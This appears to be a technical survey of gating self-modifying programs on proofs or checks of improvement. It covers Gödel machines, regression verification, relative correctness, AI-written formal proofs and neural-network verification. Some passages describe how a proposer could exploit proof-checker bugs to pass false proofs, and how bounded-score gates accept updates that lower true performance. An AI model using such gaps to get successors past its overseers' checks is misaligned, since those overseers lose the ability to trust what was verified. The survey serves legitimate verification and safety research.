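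u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here, s is the content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, and r is the reward at each step. A designer could choose a different formal goal, such as maximizing worst-case performance.

The proof searcher starts with axioms that describe everything relevant to this goal:

- *Hardware:* how each instruction changes the memory. One axiom might state that the pointer to the current instruction increases by 1 unless the program jumps elsewhere.
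- *Rewards and costs:* which inputs count as rewards, and what each computation or physical action costs.
- *Environment:* how future inputs may depend on the machine's past outputs. These axioms can be weak, for example stating only that the environment follows one of a given set of probability distributions.
- *Initial state:* the text of p. The program can contain this description for the same reason that a program can print its own code.
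- *Utility:* the definition of u.

Standard axioms for arithmetic, probability and strings complete the list.

The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs. A proof technique can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule to two earlier theorems or delete a theorem to free memory. It has no instruction for writing an arbitrary line, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. It can also read part of the machine's memory and add what it finds as a theorem with a time label. Schmidhuber includes this instruction because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

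Each proof technique has a prior probability, and shorter techniques have higher probabilities. In phase i, the searcher tries every technique whose probability P is at least 1/2ⁱ and runs it for up to 2ⁱ × P steps. Suppose a technique has probability 1/1,024 and needs 1,000 steps to finish its proof. It gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11, and 1,024 in phase 20, when it succeeds. All the trials through phase 20 together take at most about two million steps, because the probabilities add up to no more than 1.

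A technique can also write a program called switchprog, which would carry out a change to p. The searcher is looking for a proof of a *target theorem* about some time t₁ in the near future:

u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁))

The left side is the expected reward if the machine hands control to switchprog at t₁, and the right side is the expected reward if it keeps running p. When a proof ends in a statement of this form, an instruction called check confirms that t₁ has not passed and sets the switchbit to 1. At t₁, switchprog takes over and may replace all of p, including the proof searcher.

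Running p includes searching for other changes, so the right side of the target theorem covers any better change that p would find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal". This optimality follows almost directly from the target theorem, and it does not mean that the new program is the best possible. The comparison with waiting can also make a target theorem hard to prove, because the proof must account for what the current searcher might still find.

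Some changes are easy to prove worthwhile, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which saves more time over a long life than the change takes to make. The machine can prove this without calculating the expected utility of making the change or of not making it. In an environment where repeating one action as fast as possible earns the most reward, the machine might delete its proof searcher. It may also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change increases expected utility as its current function defines it.

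Schmidhuber answers the objection from Rice's theorem by saying that the machine cannot profit from an improvement whose utility is undecidable, and "will therefore simply ignore it". He adds that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is correct, but the proofs may be too long to find, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that a machine with limited resources also misses improvements for this reason.

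Schmidhuber's further claim, that people cannot do much either when no proof exists, is less convincing, since people often adopt a program because it did well in tests. A Gödel machine can do the same only if its axioms specify how test results affect expected reward. "Better" then means better according to the probabilities in the axioms. If those are wrong, a change that was proved better can do harm.

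A program that reasons in a formal system with enough arithmetic cannot establish in general that a successor using the same system will prove only true statements. By Löb's theorem, such a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only for statements S that it already proves.

### What a proof-checking gate misses

Moser and colleagues prove that a program that accepts only provable improvements misses infinitely many real ones. They compare the pairs of programs (p, q) in which q is provably better than p with the pairs in which q is better, whether or not a proof exists.

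A program can produce the first list. It goes through all possible texts in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof of "J(q) > J(p)" for some p and q, and prints the pair if it is.

No program can produce the second list, even in the running example, because confirming that q is better can require confirming that p runs forever, which no procedure can do in every case.

The two lists must therefore differ. If the axioms are true, every provable pair is a real improvement, so the lists differ only in the improvements that the gate misses. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were finitely many, a program could produce the second list by adding them to the first.

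Adding true axioms makes more improvements provable, but the same argument applies to the larger system as long as a program can list that system's axioms.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example of a better successor that the gate cannot accept. Suppose the incumbent searches for a contradiction in the gate's axioms and outputs 1 if it finds one. If the axioms are true, it never finds one, so it scores 0 and a program that always outputs 1 is better. But proving this from the axioms would also prove that they are consistent, which the theorem rules out.

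### When the gate misses nothing

In the running example, the gate misses an improvement only when the incumbent fails and there is no proof that it fails. A designer can avoid this by starting with an incumbent that outputs 0 on input 0, because a step-by-step record of its run proves that it scores 0. A better candidate outputs 1 after finitely many steps, and the record of that run proves that it scores 1. If the axioms correctly describe what each instruction does, the two records together prove that J(q) > J(p), so the gate misses no improvement on this incumbent.

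This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which applies even to a single incumbent with a known score, because the gate in the theorem receives only p and q, while a proof-checking gate also receives a proof. A rejection shows only that the submitted text is not a valid proof, and another text might be. We also cannot compute from q an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, because we could then decide whether q is better by checking every text up to that length.

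The diagonal candidate q has to run the gate on a particular text c, a purported proof that q is better, and do the opposite of what the verdict implies. A sound gate must reject c, since q would output 0 if the gate accepted it. After the rejection, q outputs 1. The record of this run is a valid proof that q is better, so the gate accepts q if the proposer submits that record instead of c. If q instead tries every text until the gate accepts one and then outputs 0, a sound gate never accepts any of them. In that case q runs forever and scores 0, so the gate has not missed an improvement.

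The same reasoning applies whenever it is semi-decidable whether a successor is better than the given incumbent. If the programs halt on every input and are scored by a weighted average over test cases, a record of the tests proves that the successor is better once its measured lead exceeds the total weight of the untested cases.

A gate that requires proof of no regressions will reject some successors that have none, however well the incumbent is understood. Suppose the correct output is always 1 and the incumbent always outputs 1. Let a successor q, on input n, check the first n texts for a proof of a contradiction from the gate's axioms, then output 0 if it finds one and 1 if it does not. If the axioms are true, q always outputs 1, but this cannot be proved from them, so the gate rejects q. An improver can avoid most such cases by writing code that is easy to prove correct.

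### Checking each change

Software engineers also separate finding proofs from checking them. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, a computer receives a program from an untrusted source, along with a proof that the program obeys a safety rule, such as never reading memory outside a permitted area. The computer checks the proof before it runs the program, as in the successor case, but the proof is of safety rather than improvement.

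*Translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed in 1998, applies a similar idea to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. Proving a compiler correct means proving that it correctly translates every program it might be given, and changing the compiler can invalidate the proof. A validator takes one translation at a time and tries to prove that the machine code does what the source code does. It may find no proof for a correct translation, but the engineers can then translate that program another way. The equivalent for a self-modifying program is to prove each change correct without proving anything about the system that proposed it.

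Both methods compare a program with a rule or a source text, whereas *regression verification* compares a new version with the old one. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) explains how a tool can do this by generating a single program that contains both versions and verifying that they give the same output on the same input. The problem is undecidable in general, but two versions of a program usually have similar structures, which can make a proof much easier.

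For example, here are three ways to add up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
f(n):  if n = 0: return 0
       otherwise: return n + f(n - 1)

g(n):  if n = 0: return 0
       otherwise: return g(n - 1) + n

h(n):  if n = 0: return 0
       if n = 1: return 1
       otherwise: return n + (n - 1) + h(n - 2)
```

To compare f and g, a tool can assume that the inner calls f(n − 1) and g(n − 1) return the same number. Then n + f(n − 1) equals g(n − 1) + n, because the order of addition does not matter. The tool can therefore prove that f and g give the same output whenever both halt, without working out what either function computes.

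The method does not work directly on f and h, because f calls itself on n − 1 and h calls itself on n − 2. Replacing f(n − 1) with its definition solves this, because for n ≥ 2, f(n) becomes n + (n − 1) + f(n − 2), which has the same form as h(n). The 2022 paper automates this step, called unrolling, in a tool named RVT. The tool can prove some pairs of functions equivalent that no other verification tool could.

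Other methods reduce the work further. According to *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018), some tools examine only the behavior that a change affects, and others verify inputs in stages, so an unfinished analysis still gives a guarantee for some of those inputs. A tool can also reuse intermediate results from its analysis of the previous version. *Reusing Precisions for Efficient Regression Verification* (2013) tested this on industrial code and found that it made verification significantly faster.

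A proof that two programs are equivalent is useful when "better" means faster or smaller. A gate can accept a candidate if a proof shows that its outputs are unchanged and a measurement or a second proof shows that it is faster. An equivalence proof can never show that a candidate has a higher semantic score, because equivalent programs have the same score.

### A formal definition of "more correct"

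A candidate that fixes an error has to change some outputs. Research on *relative correctness* defines when such a change is an improvement. Let the specification R be the set of all acceptable pairs of inputs and outputs, and let P be the set of pairs that program p produces. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (2016) calls the set of inputs on which p meets the specification its *competence domain*. A program p′ is *more correct* than p if its competence domain contains that of p:

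(R ∩ P′)L ⊇ (R ∩ P)L

The intersection R ∩ P contains the acceptable pairs that p produces. Composing it with L, the relation that links every input to every output, records only which inputs occur in those pairs. These inputs form the competence domain of p. If the competence domain of p′ is strictly larger than that of p, p′ is *strictly* more correct.

This definition allows p′ to give different outputs from p. Suppose the task is to output any prime factor of a number greater than 1. Program p outputs 2 for every even number and 0 for every odd number, while p′ always outputs the largest prime factor. On input 6, p outputs 2 and p′ outputs 3, and both are acceptable. Since p′ also succeeds on odd numbers, it is strictly more correct.

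This is another name for the requirement that q succeed wherever p does. No procedure can decide in general whether p and q meet it, but a gate can check a proof that a particular pair does.

The definition suits repeated self-modification. If p″ is more correct than p′ and p′ is more correct than p, then p″ is more correct than p, so a chain of such updates never loses a success that the first program had. *Programming Without Refining* (2018) notes that a more correct program is also at least as reliable, whatever the probabilities of the different inputs, because it succeeds on every input where the other program does. A designer can therefore know, without predicting how people will use the program, that an update won't make it less reliable.

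The drawback is that many pairs of programs cannot be compared. If p succeeds only on even numbers and q succeeds on every number except 2, neither is more correct than the other, although most people would prefer q. A weighted average could rank them, but someone would first have to choose the weights.

Relative correctness also explains why regression verification doesn't need a specification. *Programming Without Refining* states that p′ is more correct than p for every possible specification exactly when p′ *refines* p. For programs without random choices, this means that p′ gives the same output as p wherever p halts. Without a specification, then, the only way to guarantee no regressions is to keep every old output.

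### Proofs written by AI

The main objection to requiring proofs used to be the work they took, and AI has changed this quickly. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines in the proof language Lean in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, and 34 noteworthy deviations that the team had to resolve.

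Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports a similar result for a formalization that people had expected to take years. In both cases the agents had a published human proof to follow, but a system that accepts new software only with a proof needs proofs that nobody has written before.

AI can now produce such proofs too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of proof previously required years of expert effort. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on large numbers of generated inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports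 that the method automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications. The proofs cover every input up to a size limit, whereas a test checks for a crash on one input at a time.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. While trying to complete the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

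EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 starting points in the libraries, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but a program could do this and still return the wrong answer. For zlib, a compression method, Claude also proved that the code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard.

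A proof about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for the x86 processors in most desktop computers and servers. It covers the behavior of a Linux process from start to finish as it runs one program, including the program's standard C library code. The security companies Zellic and V12 produced the proof using AI models guided by human experts.

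A gate that accepts AI-written proofs depends heavily on its proof checker, because a capable proposer may find a bug in the checker more easily than a real proof. De Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs, and refers to two August 2026 reports of bugs that could make Lean's checker accept false proofs.

In response, Lean's developers added a new checker, con-leche. Claude wrote it under close human supervision and proved that any collection of definitions and theorems the checker accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot contain a contradiction. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a consistent Lean cannot prove its own consistency. De Moura reports that con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official checker. It checks Lean's main mathematical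 library of 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

The official checker's verification of the proof about con-leche is a small example of a program accepting a successor on the basis of a proof. Errors in the compiler could still affect con-leche, so the developers had an AI translate it into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would have to be accepted by both programs, which are built with different compilers. De Moura warns that the current method of using such additional checkers does not scale to the largest projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines.

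A correct checker also cannot tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. It argues that AI-generated Lean code is important evidence, but that readers should run certain tests before relying on it. It adds that nobody had yet done this systematically for the OpenAI papers. For example, code can pass the checker while proving a weaker theorem than the paper's or assuming an extra axiom. A gate for successors avoids both problems if it fixes the axioms and supplies the final statement itself, but then its designer has to get that statement right.

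### Specifying "better" for a learned system

For the libraries that Claude verified, the specification was easy to state. A program should not crash, and a compression routine should follow its published standard. No comparable specification exists for the claim that one version of a language model gives better advice than another. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that proofs of increased utility are difficult to obtain for learning systems evaluated through noisy observations, and replaces them with statistical evidence. Lu points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code of its own coding agents, uses benchmark results instead of proofs.

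This problem would remain even if proofs were easier to produce, because a designer must first define J. The designer could define it by a fixed list of questions with approved answers. This definition is completely formal, but running both models on the list settles which one is better, so a proof adds little. The list also gives no information about how the models would answer other questions.

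Another option is to define J as the expected satisfaction of future users. This is closer to what the designer wants, and it fits the Gödel machine's utility function, with satisfaction as the reward. The formula is short, but proving anything about it requires axioms about what users will ask and how they will respond to each answer. If those axioms are false, the program could accept a worse model even if its proof checker works correctly.

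Parts of a learned system do have precise specifications. An AI agent consists of a trained model and ordinary code that runs tools, stores results and restricts access to files. A gate could require proof that a new version of this code never opens a forbidden file, or that it produces the same results as the old version in less time. If an update changes the model's parameters to improve its advice, the gate can still check the file restriction, but it can't check the improvement because there is no formal statement of it.

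## Limiting the question to what can be decided

A gate that requires proofs still tests whether J(q) > J(p), and it rejects every improvement submitted without a proof. A designer can instead choose a narrower question for which a gate can be both sound and complete, but the answer to that question may differ from the answer to the original one.

### A score with a time limit

In the running example, a program p scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, however long this takes. Moser and colleagues add a limit of T steps. The *bounded score* J_T(p) is 1 if p halts on input 0 within T steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. It can always be computed by running p for T steps.

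This makes an exhaustive search possible. The searcher has a limit T on the running time of each program, a limit B on the number of proposals, and a limit T_E on the time the proposer may spend on each proposal:

```
searcher, on incumbent p and proposer E:
    run p on input 0 for at most T steps to find J_T(p)
    for i = 0 to B - 1:
        run E(p, i) for at most T_E steps
        if it has not finished: go on to the next i
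        q := its output
        run q on input 0 for at most T steps to find J_T(q)
        if J_T(q) > J_T(p): return q
    return "none"
```

The searcher simulates at most T + B × (T_E + T) steps, so it always halts. With a million steps per program (T), 1,000 proposals (B) and 10,000 steps per proposal (T_E), the maximum is about a billion steps. Every program it returns has a higher bounded score than p. If each of the first B proposals finishes in time and one of them has a higher bounded score than p, the searcher returns an improvement. It needs the limit T_E because it accepts any code as a proposer, including code that loops forever.

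Any procedure that always halts may compute the limits from p and the proposer's code, so they need not be fixed numbers. But no such procedure can choose a long enough time limit for every program that eventually outputs 1, because we could use it to decide the halting problem.

The diagonal candidate does not defeat a gate for the bounded score. It runs out of time while simulating the gate, as in the earlier example with a limit of a million steps. Its bounded score is therefore 0, so rejecting it is correct, even though the candidate would eventually output 1.

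The diagonal argument does limit how fast such a gate can be. If a gate always answered in far fewer than T steps, the diagonal candidate could run the gate and do the opposite within its time limit, so the gate would be wrong about the bounded score. A gate that is right about J_T for every candidate must therefore spend roughly T steps on some of them, so analyzing their code is not much faster than running it.

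### Interactive tasks

An agent's score may depend on a series of actions and observations instead of a single output. Moser and colleagues show that the searcher still works under these assumptions:

- The task ends after a fixed number of steps, H.
- There are finitely many possible actions and observations.
- A program can compute the probability of each observation and the reward for each complete history, and all these numbers are fractions.
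- The agent has a limited number of computing steps for each action. If it exceeds the limit, it takes a default action.

A program can then follow every possible history, multiply its probability by its reward, and add up the results to get the exact expected reward. The agent's code determines its action at each point, so the tree of histories branches only where different observations are possible. If each of the H steps has k possible observations, the tree has at most k^H endpoints.

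With two possible observations per step and ten steps, there are 1,024 endpoints. With ten possible observations and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰, which would take a computer more than 3,000 years to evaluate at a billion per second. An agent that reads web pages has far more than ten possible observations, so designers usually sample histories instead. Even an exact calculation covers only the modeled environment and leaves out effects after step H. It can also favor the wrong agent if the model's probabilities are wrong.

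### A rising bounded score and a falling true score

With only one task, an accepted candidate outputs 1, so it cannot be worse than the incumbent. It may be no better, since the incumbent may also output 1 after the time limit. With several tasks, an accepted candidate can be much worse than the incumbent.

Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that shows this. Suppose there are six tasks, and the correct output on each is 1. The true score counts all successes, while the bounded score counts only those within T steps. In the table, "fast" means the program outputs 1 within T steps, and "slow" means it waits T + 1 steps and then outputs 1.

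| Program | Task 0 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | fails | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | fast | fast | slow | slow | fails | fails | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | fast | fast | fast | fails | fails | fails | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three updates. Each update turns one slow success into a fast one and another into a failure, and the gate cannot detect the second change. No adversary is involved, and none of these programs runs the gate or predicts its verdicts.

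A single update can lower the true score more than this whole series does. Suppose the candidate to replace p₀ is fast on task 0 and fails on all the others. The bounded score rises from 0 to 1, so the gate accepts the candidate, but the true score falls from 6 to 1.

However, the true score is never below the bounded score, because every fast success is also a success. Once the system has reached p₃, any further update that the gate accepts has a true score of at least 4.

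Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the time limit short for routine updates and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. If the longer limit gives the slow answers time to finish, the four programs score 6, 5, 4 and 3 in the re-test. These scores show that p₃ solves three fewer tasks than p₀, whereas comparing p₃ only with p₂ would show a loss of one. The designer can then restore p₀ if someone has kept a copy.

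A longer limit has the same weakness for answers that take even longer. Moser and colleagues do not establish how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of re-tests. Sometimes, though, the time limit is part of what "better" means. If users always give up after T steps, later answers have no value, and the designer wants the bounded score.

### The objection that real computers are finite

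One might object that everything about a real computer is decidable because its memory is finite. A computer with M bits of memory and no outside input has 2^M possible states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without halting, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. We can therefore decide whether it halts by running it for that long.

This is correct, but the check is usually far too slow. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the number of cases near 2⁸⁰ rather than 2^1,000,000, the number of states a one-megabit memory can have. Checking even 2⁸⁰ cases would take two weeks at a billion billion cases per second.

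A checker can test a program on a finite computer by running two copies of it, one twice as fast as the other, and watching for a moment when their states match. This takes little more than twice the memory of the original, whereas Melo and colleagues say that the checker must be a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. Time is the greater obstacle, but a gate also cannot use this method on a successor that needs all of the gate's own memory.

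Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. A feedforward neural network always halts because it performs a fixed series of calculations on its input. If the input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. We can run the network on each one and use a *judge function*, a program that determines whether the output is acceptable for that input. They call the question "decidable, though intractable". A color image of 32 by 32 pixels, with eight bits for each color value, has 24,576 bits, so there are 2^24,576 possible inputs.

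Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, and an agent may call the model repeatedly. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee with a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a penalty that grows with running time, but unlike the counter, the penalty stops the system only if the system acts on it.

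They write that guaranteed halting also makes other non-trivial properties decidable. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is also finite, because questions about programs that always halt can still be undecidable when there are infinitely many inputs.

Where the check is feasible, passing it guarantees that every output satisfies the judge function. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question can still have the answer "not aligned", and that defining the judge function is difficult. The result also doesn't rank two programs that both pass.

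### One finite machine and all finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that the question is decidable for a single finite system but can be *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, gives the standard example of linear temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Deciding whether a finite system meets such a requirement is PSPACE-complete. Großmann notes that such results describe the worst case, so particular systems may be easy to check.

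Gumbau Mezquita's other result concerns all finite systems at once. It relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no procedure can confirm exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite *structure* is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as computers and the cables that connect them.

The proof turns any program m into a sentence that describes a complete, halting run of m as a grid. Each row of the grid represents a step, and each column represents a memory cell. The sentence requires that:

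1. The steps and memory cells are in order.
2. The opening row contains the starting state of m.
3. Each later row follows from the row before it by the rules of m.
4. Some row contains the halting state.

A finite structure that fits this description exists exactly when m halts, so the negation of the sentence is true in all finite structures exactly when m runs forever. A procedure that could confirm every sentence true in all finite structures could therefore confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so, and no procedure can do this. A procedure can detect any sentence that is false in some finite structure, because a search through larger and larger structures eventually finds a counterexample. Deciding whether a sentence is true in all finite structures is Π₁-complete in the arithmetical hierarchy.

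A gate can check each successor for the machine that will run it, and the difficulty is then how much computation the check takes. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for all finite configurations, because it may adopt any of them next. But if the hardware has a maximum size, the number of configurations is also finite. The problem is undecidable only when one procedure has to answer every such question for systems of unlimited size. Even then, some guarantees are easy to prove for all sizes. For example, a check that replaces any output above 100 with 100 keeps the output within that limit however large the memory is.

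### Hardness results for neural networks

Many neural networks combine additions and multiplications with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A typical verification question is whether the output meets some condition for every input in a given region. For example, does the network still recognize a stop sign if every pixel changes slightly?

This question is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that show the connection. Each turns a formula into a network with one input per variable. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs make the formula true, and the second becomes positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that proves the first output never reaches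 1 unless the second is positive has therefore proved that the formula can never be true.

Making the network narrow does not remove the difficulty. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) packs all the variables into a single input number by writing each one as a base-4 digit, 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the values true, false, true become 0.131.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies such results to AI safety. If a network architecture can carry out any computation, its non-trivial semantic properties are undecidable by Rice's theorem. Language models in use have a limited input length and finite numerical precision, so Agarwal notes that NP-hardness is the relevant limit for them.

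Agarwal states that NP-hardness applies to every non-trivial alignment property of feedforward networks, but this is too broad. Whether a network gives a certain output on one input is a non-trivial property, and running the network once is enough to check it. The difficulty comes from asking about all inputs in a region.

Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier cannot be both sound and complete because it can examine only finitely many inputs. In Agarwal's example, a program outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same test results if no test input lies between those values, although only the first program is aligned. But a gate has the program's code and can read θ directly, so the argument limits only gates that rely entirely on tests.

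Some questions about networks are much harder. Großmann cites a result about transformers, the architecture behind most language models, simplified so that each attention operation reads from only one position. Verifying even simple properties of these simplified transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists, whether or not P equals NP.

### What current verifiers can prove

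Most leading tools calculate bounds on each neuron's value and divide the input region when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 0.8. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so we can conclude only that the output lies between −0.5 and 1, which doesn't rule out values above 0.8.

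The bounds improve if we divide the region:

| Inputs | First term | Second term | Bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The output stays below 0.8 in all three parts, which completes the proof. In a large network, the number of parts can become enormous.

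In the 2026 competition, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, although some problems for the largest one allowed only a single pixel to change. The image transformers had only two or three layers. One set of problems concerned text, but the tools verified only a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produced its input.

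Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so a gate that relies on such a tool may not be sound. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that others can check. They also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

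Most of the problems concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. We could then call q better than p if it is correct and robust on more images in a fixed test set. Whether q is better in this sense is decidable, but a check may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

Ladner and colleagues report results for three pairs of image classifiers, each made up of a standard network and a wider version. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The tool timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. Any of these images might be robust, so the true share lies between the proved share and the sum of the proved and timed-out shares:

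| Test set and largest change per color value | Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
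| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in every pair, so these totals do not show which network is more robust. A sound gate could accept a candidate only if the bottom of its range were above the top of the incumbent's. Even then, the guarantee would cover only small changes to these test images. It would not show that the candidate classifies other images better.

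### Comparing a network with its predecessor

An update often changes a network only slightly, and a verifier can use this. Suppose network q is an exact copy of network p. If we bound each network's output separately and find that both lie between 0 and 1, these bounds show only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a method by Teuber and colleagues that also bounds the difference between the two networks at every layer. For identical networks, this difference stays at 0 throughout, which proves that they are equivalent on the whole input region.

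*SimCert* (2026) discusses this approach for compressed networks, which use less memory or computation than the originals. Their parameters differ only slightly from the originals', so tracking the difference between the two networks gives much tighter bounds than analyzing each one separately.

A bound on how much the scores of a program p and its successor q can differ can rule out regressions. Suppose that, throughout some region, p scores "cat" at least 1 higher than any other label, and no score differs by more than 0.3 between p and q. The lead of "cat" can shrink by at most 0.6, so q also answers "cat" throughout the region. If q is also faster, it is better in that it gives the same answers sooner. But the bound cannot show that "cat" is correct or that q fixes any of p's mistakes.

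A verifier can also reuse work from verifying the previous version. *MUC-G4* (2025) records which combinations of conditions led to contradictions when it verified the original network, then uses them to shorten the search when verifying the compressed one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lists related tools, including IVAN, which reuses successful ways of dividing a problem into cases. These methods reduce the computation needed to check whether an update preserves a stated property, but they don't change the property.

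For large language models, researchers have concentrated on whether two implementations perform the same computation. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares versions of a model written in different software frameworks. It also describes TrainVerify, which checks that training spread over many machines follows the original training procedure. TrainVerify works in stages and on reduced data sizes to handle the largest models. Such tools can certify that a faster implementation is still the same model, or that training followed the intended steps, but not that the trained model is better than its predecessor.

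### Restricting the permitted updates

A designer can permit only certain kinds of change instead of examining arbitrary candidates. For example, a program that multiplies three matrices A, B and C can compute (AB)C or A(BC), which are mathematically equal. If A and C are 10 by 1,000 and B is 1,000 by 10, the usual method needs 200,000 scalar multiplications for (AB)C and 20 million for A(BC). A gate can permit this change of order whenever it reduces the count. Every accepted update preserves the result, apart from rounding, and needs fewer multiplications. The gate is sound for this meaning of "better", but it will never accept a new way of solving the problem.

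*Learning to Formulate* (2026) applies a similar idea to the design of hardware and software for AI. An AI agent changes a design using templates that need to be proved correct only once. After a change, the system rechecks the affected parts and everything that depends on them, and keeps the other proofs. The final design comes with a proof that it performs the intended computation, but the proof does not by itself show that the new design is faster or cheaper than the old one.

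Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from a finite set of components and operations that people have proved safe. The number of possible systems is still infinite, because the operations can be repeated and combined.

A type system, such as Coq's, restricts the programs themselves rather than the changes made to them. Every successor that passes Coq's type checker returns a value on every input, but the restriction rules out some useful programs. The programs in such a language that take a number and return a number can be numbered. The function that runs program n on input n and adds 1 has a value for every n, but no program in the language computes it, because its value at n always differs from program n's output on n.

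It follows that nobody can write a complete interpreter for the language in the language itself, so a self-modifying program written in it cannot contain a gate that runs every candidate until it halts. The gate needs a time limit or must be written in a more powerful language. A successor that is guaranteed to halt also isn't necessarily better than the original. Even when all the programs halt, no algorithm can decide in general whether a successor has regressions.

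With still simpler programs, a gate can rule out regressions on infinitely many inputs. Suppose p and q each read a string of digits from left to right, remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in, and answer yes or no at the end, and that a third program of this kind always gives the correct answer. If p has 10 states, q has 20 and the third program has 5, the gate has at most 1,000 combinations of states to check.

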